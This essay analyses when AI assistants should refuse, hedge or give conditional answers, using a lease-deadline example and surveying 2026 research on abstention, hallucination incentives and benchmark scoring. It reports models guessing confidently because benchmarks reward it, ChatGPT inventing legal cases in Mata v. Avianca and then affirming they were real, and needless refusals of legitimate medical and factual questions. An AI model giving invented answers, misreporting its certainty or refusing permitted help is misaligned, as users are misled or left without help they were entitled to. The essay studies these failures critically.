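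Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. Chow assumed that the designer knew them, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they are usually unknown in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case.

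Overconfidence can do a lot of damage when errors have serious consequences. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*c*, where *c* is 9. If an assistant's confidence in its answer is 95%, the estimated value of answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5. If such answers are right only 80% of the time, the true value is 0.80 − 0.20 × 9, or −1.0, and the assistant should have refused.

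### Adding a condition

Now suppose the assistant gives the date under a condition that has a probability *p* of being true. A share *q* of users check the condition, which costs each of them *k* in time and trouble. If it holds, they have the right answer. If it doesn't, they know not to use the answer and are no better off than after a refusal. On average they gain *p* − *k*. Everyone else acts as if the condition held, so for them the reply works like a flat answer. The value of the conditional answer is:

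*q*(*p* − *k*) + (1 − *q*)(*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*)

For a single user, *q* is the probability that she checks. If *p* = 0.7, *c* = 9 and *k* = 0.1, a flat answer is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 9, or −2.0, while a user who checks gains 0.7 − 0.1, or 0.6. The conditional answer is then better than refusal only if *q* is above 2.0/2.6, or about 0.77.

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for tenants. The table shows how the result changes with them.

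| Case | *p* | *c* | *k* | Value of a flat answer | Share who must check for the conditional answer to beat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.7 | 9 | 0.1 | −2.0 | 77% |
| Better evidence | 0.85 | 9 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 40% |
| Worse evidence | 0.3 | 9 | 0.1 | −6.0 | 97% |
| Less harm from an error | 0.7 | 3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 25% |
| Little harm from an error | 0.7 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | None |
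| Severe harm from an error | 0.7 | 99 | 0.1 | −29.0 | 98% |
| A harder check | 0.7 | 9 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 91% |
| A check that costs more than it gains | 0.7 | 9 | 0.8 | −2.0 | Refusal is always better |

The conditional answer is better than the flat one whenever (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *k* and at least some users check. With the starting values, the expected loss is 2.7 and the burden of checking is 0.1. When an error would matter and the check is easy, an unqualified date is rarely the best choice, so the main choice is between the conditional answer and refusal.

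The formula assumes that the reply covers only one start date. If the reply also covers the true start date, a tenant who finds 1 January in her lease still gets her deadline. Users who check then gain 1 − *k*, or 0.9, and the share of users who must check falls from 77% to 69%.

The formula also assumes that the answer follows from the condition. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the assistant misread the notice period, which would make its date wrong whatever the start date. Users who check would then gain only 0.25 on average, because some would confirm the start date and then rely on a bad calculation. The share who must check would rise to 90%. Because even a small risk of misreading the lease has this much effect, the assistant should quote the clause it used.

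### What a refusal is worth

Scoring refusal as zero assumes that a refused user ends up no better or worse off. That is reasonable for someone who was only curious, but the tenant still needs a date. She may get one from a better or worse source, or let the matter drop. If she wants to leave and does nothing, she will miss the deadline, which is as bad for her as acting on a date that is too late.

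The next table uses the same starting values and changes only what happens after the refusal. The assumptions are that the worse source answers without caveats and is right 60% of the time, and that a paid adviser is right 98% of the time and costs 0.3.

| After the refusal | Value of refusing | Share who must check for the conditional answer to be better |
|---|---|---|
| She was only curious and drops the matter | 0 | 77% |
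| She pays the adviser | 0.5 | 96% |
| She asks the worse source | −3.0 | None |
| Half of users ask the worse source and half pay the adviser | −1.25 | 29% |
| She wants to leave but does nothing | −9.0 | None |

In general, if refusing is worth *r*, the threshold for a flat answer becomes (*c* + *r*)/(1 + *c*). With a penalty *c* of 9, the threshold is 95% when a refusal sends users to the adviser and 60% when it sends them to the worse source. So a refusal is worth most when it directs users to somebody who can help.

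Refusals can be useful when a reasonable second source answers instead, as an experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues shows. Besides single models, they tested a fact-checking procedure in which some models propose findings and another audits them. On its own, the procedure declined to decide on almost half of the 300 claims and reached the right verdict on only 153 to 164. The researchers then used the verdict of a single 9-billion-parameter model wherever the procedure declined. This combination was right on 195 claims, compared with 186 for the single model alone.

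Refusals can also do direct harm, and the best evidence of this comes from safety refusals. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes IatroBench, a benchmark of 60 clinical scenarios that counts the harm from withholding help as well as the harm from bad advice. The scenarios involve people who can't get ordinary medical help or have already tried to. In one, a patient who needed to reduce the dose of a medicine received only a generic referral, while a psychiatrist who described the same problem received detailed guidance. A physician rated some replies as harmful for what they left out, and an AI judge gave 73% of those replies a harm score of zero. Developers who use such a judge to score refusals may be missing this harm without knowing it.

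### When a less specific answer is enough to act on

The tenant may not need the exact date. If the lease allows early notice, 30 June 2028 is safe whatever the start date.

If she gives notice early, she must decide to leave up to a year sooner than necessary. Suppose that reduces the value of being in time from 1 to 0.7. This is still more than the 0.6 that a one-branch conditional answer gives users who check, and it doesn't depend on *q*. If the signed lease is easy to find, a conditional answer that covers every start date is better, at 0.9. The assistant can give her both answers, with 30 June 2028 as the date to use if she hasn't found the lease by then.

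The direction of an error also matters. The basic formula assigns the same loss to every wrong date, but 30 September 2028 is dangerous only if the term began before 1 April. If it began later, she would give notice early. Suppose half of the 30% chance of error is on this harmless side and early notice is worth 0.7, as before. A flat "30 September 2028" is then worth about −0.5 instead of −2.0, which is still worse than refusing, but by much less.

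Generalising helps in this way only if some action is safe across the whole range. For the dog whose weight is missing, too little or too much prednisone could do harm, so a range of doses doesn't tell the owner which dose is safe. An action can also be safe in one respect but not another. Giving notice early protects the tenant when the start date is unknown, but if she hasn't decided whether to leave, she could lose a home she wanted to keep.

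### Refusals in a working system

AVA is an AI research assistant that answers questions from a library of World Bank reports. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied its use by more than 2,200 people in 116 countries between May and August 2025. A checking model splits each draft answer into claims, calculates the share supported by the reports and measures how well independent sources agree. If either score is too low or there is too little evidence, AVA refuses, briefly explains why and suggests other ways to ask the question.

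At first the library held about 50 reports, and AVA refused 40% to 70% of questions. On 9 July 2025 the team expanded it to more than 4,000 reports without changing the threshold for answering. The refusal rate fell below 10% and stayed there for the rest of the study. The early refusals were therefore mostly due to the small library. If the team had lowered the threshold instead, AVA would have refused less often, but its answers would have had weaker support.

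Interviews with 20 users found that they reacted differently when AVA said "I don't know". Several took it as a sign that AVA didn't invent things, and one researcher treated it as a clue to gaps in the research. Others rephrased their questions until they got an answer. One found the wording rude, and another said that if AVA kept refusing, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Repeated refusals led some users to switch to other tools, so the value of refusing them depended on the answers those tools gave.

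One user suggested something close to a partial answer. AVA hadn't found material on his region but had sent him useful information about another region. He wanted it to explain what it had found, then ask for details such as a year, a mineral or a government agency so it could search again.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt argue that a refusal works only if users can read it as a judgement about the evidence. They don't conclude that systems should refuse less. In their account, AVA's users took the early refusals as a sign of the system's limits, but could see the later ones as a sign of reliability. This is plausible, but it rests on interviews with volunteers, and the researchers didn't measure how the same people read refusals before and after the expansion. Answers also became much more common at the same time, which alone could have improved users' opinion of AVA.

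The study also doesn't show that AVA's caution made people's work easier. Among participants who completed the final survey, those randomly offered access reported saving no more time than those on the waiting list. Nearly three quarters of users came for only one session, and the published figures don't show whether refusals discouraged them from returning.

### How refusals and caveats change what users do

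Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested reactions to refusals in a controlled experiment, described in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 adults in the United States 18 general questions with prepared replies, some right and some wrong. In four of the five groups, either two or four of the 18 replies were refusals. Two of those four groups also saw a short reason, either that the system had found too little information or that its information conflicted.

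Participants were most satisfied with right answers, then wrong answers, then refusals. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, so they weren't simply fooled. The table shows their average satisfaction with refusals on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Refusals among the 18 replies | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving reasons helped when refusals were rare, but the smaller improvement with four refusals wasn't statistically significant. The reasons were very short, and none identified the missing fact or where to find it, so the experiment doesn't test fuller refusals, such as one that would send the tenant to her signed lease. All five groups gave the system similar overall ratings, even though participants disliked individual refusals.

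Participants didn't rate a system's answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't read refusals as a sign of a stricter standard. But exactly half of the answers given were wrong in every group, so the systems that refused weren't more selective, and participants were right not to trust them more. The AVA interviewees had better grounds for treating refusals as a sign of care, because they could check citations against reports they knew.

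User satisfaction is a poor guide to what response a user should receive, since people in this experiment preferred an answer that was probably false to no answer. Those with a strong need for definite answers were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they rated the system that never refused more highly. Giving these users more unqualified answers would please them but expose them to more errors.

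Earlier studies measured decisions as well as ratings. Nahar and colleagues describe one in which an AI persona invented answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted more than half of them. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which readers shown a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers shown nothing, while retrieved passages were a safer aid. They also cite a finding that an "unsure" verdict from an AI fact-checker still influenced readers, which is another reason not to treat refusal as neutral.

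According to Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, an experiment by Kim and colleagues found that a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." can reduce people's over-reliance on a system and improve their accuracy. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a stated assumption, but a stated assumption gives readers something specific to check, while a hedge gives them a reason to trust the answer less. None of the experiments measures how many people would do the checking, and the choice between refusing and answering with stated assumptions depends most on that number.

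AVA's users give a rough idea of how people check answers when checking is easy. They could click on a citation to see the passage highlighted in the original report, and 17 of the 20 interviewees gave this feature the top score for usefulness. But they mostly checked only when a claim was surprising or contained a number. A lease date contains a number, but a tenant who already expected an autumn deadline might see no reason to check it. Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues also warn that people may stop checking a system that is usually right, so *q* could fall as assistants improve.

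### The case for strict refusal

One argument for strict refusal is that some users don't check the answer. The assistant can't tell who they are, and they suffer all the harm when its guess is wrong. In the starting example, a conditional answer still does more harm than good on average when 70% of users check it. The condition may also get lost when someone copies the date into a calendar or an email, whereas a refusal contains no date to copy. Jülich's mandatory "Undetermined" is based on a similar worry that people defer to fluent answers.

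The evidence that people accept invented answers supports this argument, but it comes from replies that did not indicate their lack of grounding. It therefore shows the danger of unqualified answers more clearly than the danger of conditional ones.

The best reply is that a user who would have ignored a condition may, if refused, believe the next chatbot that gives her a date, and that one might not mention the start date at all. The case for strict refusal is much stronger when the system can refer her to a good source. A housing charity's assistant could do this if staff were available to read her papers.

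A strict rule against naming 30 September 2028 does little harm if the assistant can still give the range of possible deadlines and say which fact is missing. But if the rule allows only "I can't determine the deadline", it withholds well-grounded information, and protecting people who read dates carelessly doesn't justify that.

### The case for partial answers

The case for partial answers is that people usually ask because they have something to decide, and part of the answer is often enough. The range lets the tenant act safely, and the conditional answer leaves her one fact to find. It can also make checking easier, since she knows which document to open and what to look for. A partial answer also respects her right to risk her own money if she understands the risk.

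The AI judge in Goren and colleagues' test preferred generalised answers to the originals overall, though not for the most accurate model. Such preferences are weak evidence of benefit, because Nahar and colleagues' participants preferred wrong answers to refusals.

A stronger argument for refusal is that a good refusal already names the missing fact, so a conditional answer adds only the step from that fact to the result. Once the tenant had the lease, she could take that step herself by counting back six months from the end of a five-year term. The conditional answer therefore gives her little extra help, and it shows her a specific date that she might use without checking.

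This reply becomes weaker as the step gets harder. If the lease had a break clause, a rent-free period and a rule about when a posted letter counts as received, most tenants couldn't work out the deadline from the start date alone, so an answer that worked it out from an assumed start date would be valuable. But the assistant is also more likely to make a mistake in a complicated calculation, and the earlier example showed how quickly such mistakes reduce the value of checking. Conditional answers are therefore most useful when the step is hard for the user but the assistant can do it reliably, for example by using a program for the date arithmetic and quoting the clauses it relied on.

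### Stakes, reversibility, checking and expertise

Neither refusing nor answering with stated assumptions is better in general, because the values in the formula vary between requests. Four features of the situation affect these values most.

| Feature | Withhold the exact date when | Give it under a condition when |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A late notice would cost her another year's rent | She wants a rough date for planning |
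| Reversibility | The assistant is about to send the notice itself | She is making a diary entry that she can change |
| Ease of checking | Nobody can find the signed lease | The signed lease is in her desk |
| The user's expertise | She assumes that the date she got the keys is the start date | She deals with leases regularly and knows the two can differ |

The choice depends on how likely the user is to check the assumption, as well as on the stakes. With a penalty of 99, if two users in a hundred skip the check, the harm to them is enough to cancel the benefit to the other 98, so a public chatbot should withhold the date. But a tenant who has the lease in front of her and says she will read it before acting will almost certainly check. For her, the conditional answer is worth about 0.6 however large the penalty is, provided that the assistant has the notice period right.

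A late check is more useful when the action can still be undone. If the tenant has only booked a van that she can cancel for free, she can check the lease next week and lose nothing. Once she has posted a notice that she can't withdraw, it is too late to correct the date. An assistant can therefore recommend the reversible step first, for example booking the van but not sending the notice until she has checked the lease.

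Checking may be harder than it looks. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt describe a test of three legal research tools in which 17% to 33% of queries produced invented or badly supported content. A lawyer can reject an invented case once she finds that it doesn't exist. If the case is real but doesn't support the claim, she has to read it, work out which parts are binding and check whether it is still good law. So *k* is large for a condition such as "if the court's reasoning applies to your lease", even when the reply contains a working link.

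Expertise makes checking easier but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US court sanctioned two lawyers and their firm over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had the training to check the cases and should have had the means, but when somebody questioned them, one lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. An assistant should therefore name a check that doesn't depend on the assistant, such as opening the signed lease.

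Giving conditional answers only to experts also disadvantages laypeople, as the IatroBench scenarios show. The patient who received the generic referral asked about the same clinical problem as the psychiatrist but had less access to other help. A lay tenant is in a similar position if she can't afford a lawyer. Her ability to check the stated assumption is a better basis for the decision than her occupation, and reading a start date on a signed lease takes no legal training.

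## Training and testing models on these responses

Developers train and select models partly by test scores, and many tests score a careful reply the same as a wrong one. If an ordinary benchmark included the tenant's question, the exact deadline would earn one point and any other reply would earn nothing. A model that guessed the start date at random from the 366 days of 2024 would have a small chance of getting the point, while a model that said the papers don't give the date would have no chance.

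### Why guessing wins

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces confident errors to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text in a huge collection of documents. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. The paper proves that, under simplified conditions, a model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

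The proof compares generating statements with classifying them as valid or false. A language model can serve as a classifier if statements it gives a probability above some cut-off are counted as valid. Apart from small corrections, the model's error rate when generating is at least twice its error rate when classifying an equal mix of valid and false statements. It can't classify birthdays missing from its training data better than chance, so it will also get many of them wrong when generating. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be bad at predicting its training text.

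Later training could teach the model to refuse when it is unsure, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. A search tool doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search fails to settle the question.

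OpenAI's web summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes a table of two models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The table lists their scores with and without a penalty, alongside those of an imaginary model that refuses every question.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 | 0 |
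| Refused | 52 | 1 | 100 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only 0.05 points per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, a model that refuses every question scores higher than both, so a penalised score needs to appear next to coverage.

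*Why Language Models Hallucinate* surveys ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI grader mark replies out of ten. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations or factual errors. A refusal may therefore score less than a partly invented answer.

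Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. That doesn't solve the problem, because a model that got every question wrong and gave each answer 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

### Objections and the 2026 version

The proof shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much of a model's guessing comes from developers pursuing those scores. The main leaderboards gave no credit for refusing, yet gpt-5-thinking-mini refused 52% of the SimpleQA questions. Developers can therefore train against the incentive, so test designers aren't solely responsible for guessing.

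The Tülu 3 models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstained less after a training stage that rewarded correct answers, which is some evidence for the link. Human preferences may have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models learn from those ratings.

The peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* on 22 April 2026. It uses the term "open rubric" for a question that states how the grader will score errors and refusals.

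A test on SimpleQA compared GPT-5-mini's responses with and without a scoring rubric in the prompt. Without one, it answered 16.0% of questions correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. When the prompt said that only right answers would earn credit, it declined just 1.5%. Right answers rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but wrong answers rose to 76.7%. Only about six of the roughly 62 extra answers per 100 questions were right, so most of its earlier refusals had been sensible.

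Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers a question twice, judges whether the answers agree, and refuses if they don't. The table shows the results when no rubric was stated. The figures are calculated from the published scores, so some may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model, queried in February 2026 | Right / wrong / refused | With the consistency check |
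|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score at every penalty tested above zero. At zero, the score also improved, but the researchers had replaced the check with a different procedure that picked the better of the two answers and never refused.

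Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Good results with open rubrics therefore show only that a model can follow a stated rule. The model may still apply a poor rule when a tenant asks for a date without giving a threshold.

### Prompts that permit refusal

Developers can often get more refusals just by asking for them. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested this with 1,404 pairs of questions about simulated videos. In each pair, one question can be answered from the video, such as where a ball ends up, and the other can't, so the right response is to abstain. In half of the pairs, the second question is unanswerable because a wall hides the decisive moment or the video stops too early. In the other half, the video stays the same but the question changes to one it can't answer, such as one about a ball of a colour that never appears.

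Their score multiplies a model's accuracy on the answerable questions by the gap between two abstention rates:

score = accuracy × max(0, *R* − *F*)

*R* is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and *F* is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. A model that always abstains, or hedges every answer in a way the judges count as abstention, scores zero because *R* and *F* are equal. A model that never abstains also scores zero for the same reason.

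| Model | *R* and *F* with an ordinary prompt | *R* and *F* when told to say "I don't know" if evidence is insufficient | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% and 0.7% | 64% and 1.7% | 0.126 to 0.447 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% and 1.5% | 83% and 4.2% | 0.199 to 0.564 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% and 1.5% | 78% and 4.3% | 0.292 to 0.467 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% and 2.8% | 76% and 25.6% | 0.160 to 0.215 |

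The instruction greatly increased justified refusals in the three larger models, with little downside. In the small Gemma model, it also caused refusals on a quarter of the answerable questions, a problem similar to the one Ling and colleagues found with their "Unknown" option.

A model may fail to refuse even when its internal activity contains the information it needs to do so. Pramono and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. At best, the classifiers scored an unanswerable case higher than an answerable one 91% of the time (chance is 50%). Shifting the activity along one direction could make the model abstain more often or less often.

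Models also detected impossible questions about four times as readily as missing visual evidence. A prompt that works on impossible questions may therefore fail when the question is sensible but the evidence is missing, as in the tenant's case.

### Fine-tuning on questions a model can't answer

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. To teach refusal, a developer can ask the model each question several times, as Li, Shung and Stadie did to estimate success rates, and find the questions it usually gets wrong. In the training examples, the developer then pairs those questions with "I don't know" and the others with their answers.

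These labels apply only to that model. Training a model on the correct answers to the hard questions risks increasing hallucinations. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on new information could reduce hallucinations at first and increase them later.

The examples also need to teach the model to check the evidence. If every question about start dates ends in a refusal, the model can learn to refuse whenever it sees the words "start date", much as the robot models in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* relied on the wording of questions. A better set would include the tenant's question twice, once with the signed lease and a definite answer, and once without the lease. The second answer could give the range of deadlines and name the missing document instead of just refusing.

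General post-training seems to help least with questions whose context lacks a necessary detail. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it improved the Tülu 3 models' abstention overall, but not on these questions.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and watch its reasoning for signs of doubt. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) compiled 102 expressions, such as "impossible to determine", that are typical of reasoning about unanswerable problems. Their system counts these expressions as the model reasons and stops the model when they become too frequent.

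One version sets the limit by running the model on problems that do have answers and recording the highest frequency reached in each. With 99 such problems and a tolerance of 5%, the limit is the 95th value in ascending order. If new problems resemble those 99, the system will wrongly interrupt at most 5% of the answerable ones. After an interruption, the developer can have the model refuse, summarise its doubts or ask the user a question. In tests on 12 models, the method worked best on mathematics.

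### Rewarding right, wrong and refused separately

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each reply and becomes more likely to produce replies like those with high rewards. Many methods compare each reward with the average reward for replies to the same question. Suppose a model tries a question ten times and gives one right answer, six wrong answers and three refusals. The table compares an ordinary reward with a three-way reward for these replies.

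| Reply | Number | Ordinary reward | Difference from the average of 0.1 | Three-way reward | Difference from the average of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | +0.9 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Refusal | 3 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Wrong | 6 | 0 | −0.1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The ordinary reward discourages refusals as much as wrong answers. The three-way reward encourages refusals, though less than right answers, and can also make the model refuse too often. If the model refuses all ten times, every reward equals the average, so nothing pushes it to try the problem again, even if it could have learned to solve it.

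A fixed penalty also can't suit every user, so the developer could instead state a different penalty in each training prompt. Kalai and colleagues used this kind of scoring to test existing models, not to train new ones. With one exception, the four models refused more often as the penalty rose. But all four still scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

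A three-way reward scores every response as right, wrong or refused, so the grader has to fit generalised claims, labelled hypotheses and conditional answers into those categories. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* comes close to rewarding generalisation when it proposes that a model should give the most useful response that meets the stated confidence threshold. A model unsure of "September 30" could then say "Sometime in autumn". The paper doesn't explain how to measure usefulness. Jiang and colleagues trained models to generalise using examples rather than a reward, and their grader would have accepted an answer as vague as "something".

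Goren and colleagues' information score could fill this gap. In the lease example, an exact date scores 1 and the one-year range scores 0.21. Suppose a true claim earns its information score and a false one loses 9 points. An exact date with a 70% chance of being right then earns −2.0 on average, as before. The range earns 0.21 because it is certain to be right, a refusal earns 0, and "something" earns almost nothing.

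Conditional answers would be fairly easy to reward in a case like this. A developer could generate artificial leases, leave out the start dates and use a program to check whether each start date proposed in an answer leads to the deadline given for it. The program should also reject conditions that the papers rule out. For a labelled hypothesis, the grader would have to confirm that the stated basis appears in the papers and that the suggested test would settle the question. The training set would need plenty of cases that call for an unconditional answer, or the model could learn to attach conditions to everything.

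### What counts as abstention

Two tests can give the same model very different scores because their judges use different definitions of abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues count expressions of uncertainty, caveats and partial answers as abstention. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, follow this definition but count clarifications and partial information only when the model doesn't commit to an answer. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* treats a hedged answer as an answer.

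The table applies three rules based on these definitions to the tenant's question. The broad rule counts any caveat or partial answer as abstention, the commitment rule counts these only if the reply doesn't commit to an answer, and the strict rule counts only outright refusals. No judge has graded these replies, so the verdicts are interpretations of the rules.

| Reply to the tenant | Broad rule | Commitment rule | Strict rule |
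|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't name the deadline without the start date." | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |
| "It falls between 30 June 2028 and 30 June 2029." | Abstains | Abstains | Answers |
| "It's probably 30 September 2028." | Abstains | Answers | Answers |
| "My untested hypothesis is 30 September 2028, based on one email." | Abstains | Unclear | Answers |
| "If the term began on 1 April 2024, it's 30 September 2028." | Abstains | Unclear | Answers |
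| Abstention rate if a model uses each equally often | 100% | 40–80% | 20% |

The abstention rate for the same replies could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The broad rule also gives full credit to a guess with a vague caveat, and the strict rule counts the accurate range of dates as a failure to abstain.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues class "What is the capital of Georgia?" as unanswerable because it could mean the country or the US state. A good conditional answer is "Tbilisi if you mean the country, Atlanta if you mean the state", but their definition doesn't make clear whether such a reply commits to an answer. Across nine models, the average abstention rate on questions with missing context was only 27.7%, and it fell to 22.0% when the models could search. If the judge counted conditional answers as attempts, some of the replies scored as failures to abstain were good ones.

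The judges also make mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues' AI judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it mislabelled abstentions and answers at the same rate, a model that actually abstained 90% of the time would be scored at about 80%, and one that abstained 10% of the time at about 20%. Small differences between models may therefore mean little. Pramono and colleagues use the majority verdict of three AI judges, which can correct an error made by one judge but not one made by all three.

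### Refusal and error rates in 2026

Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because they divide errors by different totals. In the SimpleQA results from February 2026, the first two definitions below rank the models in the same order, but the third ranks them differently.

| Model | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | As a share of answers given | As a share of questions not answered correctly |
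|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 28% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 45% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 47% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 49% | 92% |

The second column shows risk, and the third shows what a model does when it has no right answer. Gemini 3 Pro looks best in the first two columns and worst in the third. It answered the most questions correctly, but it almost never declined when it lacked the right answer. Opus 4.5 declined far more often and answered fewer questions correctly.

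AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis, appears to use the last definition. An undated article on the website Live in the Future, which discusses the April 2026 *Nature* paper, reports hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%. GPT-5.5's two figures can't both be shares of all questions, because they add up to 143%. If the 86% applies only to the questions it didn't answer correctly, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions and declined about 6%. These figures are second-hand and only a rough guide.

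Companies also choose their own measures for system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 lists accuracy, errors and abstentions on SimpleQA separately. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a "net score" of right answers minus wrong answers. On 100 questions, a net score of 20 could mean 20 right answers and 80 refusals, or 60 right and 40 wrong. Separate figures are more useful because readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

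Newer models have since replaced all of these. Zhang and colleagues' satellite test includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but these models may refuse at different rates when asked about general knowledge or a lease.

### Testing all four responses

A test of all four responses would need to check whether the evidence permitted the reply, whether it also permitted a more informative one, and whether any label or condition was accurate. Without the second check, a model could pass by refusing everything, because a refusal is almost always permitted.

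The test could present the same question with different evidence. If the assistant has the signed lease, it should give the tenant an unqualified answer. If it has only the year, it should give a range of dates. If it has two conflicting start dates, it should give a conditional answer for each. If the only clue is the informal email and the tenant asks which date to check first, a labelled hypothesis is best. If there are no papers, the assistant should refuse. People would need to decide in advance which response is best in each case, and accept more than one where they reasonably disagree.

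The table shows invented results for 100 cases, 20 of each kind. The rows show the best permitted response, and the columns show what the model did.

| Best permitted response | Flat answer | Downgraded | Hypothesis | Conditional | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat answer | 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Downgraded | 5 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Hypothesis | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Conditional | 7 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
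| Refusal | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 |

The model chose the best response in 51 cases. It gave an unqualified answer without enough evidence in 22 and refused in 18 when it could have said something useful. The other nine were less serious mistakes, such as giving a range when a conditional answer would have helped more.

Much of this wouldn't show up in an ordinary abstention test. A judge using the broad rule would report an abstention rate of 73%, because the model avoided a flat answer in 58 of the 80 cases that didn't permit one. But the model chose the best response in only 35 of the 80 (44%). A judge using the strict rule would count only the 31 refusals and report 39%, even though a better reply was available in 16 of those cases.

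The last check covers the content of the 51 well-chosen replies. If two of the conditional answers contain a wrong calculation and one hypothesis cites an email that doesn't exist, the model passes all three checks in 48 cases. Testers should report the unsupported flat answers and the needless refusals separately, because a housing charity and a search engine company would weigh them differently.
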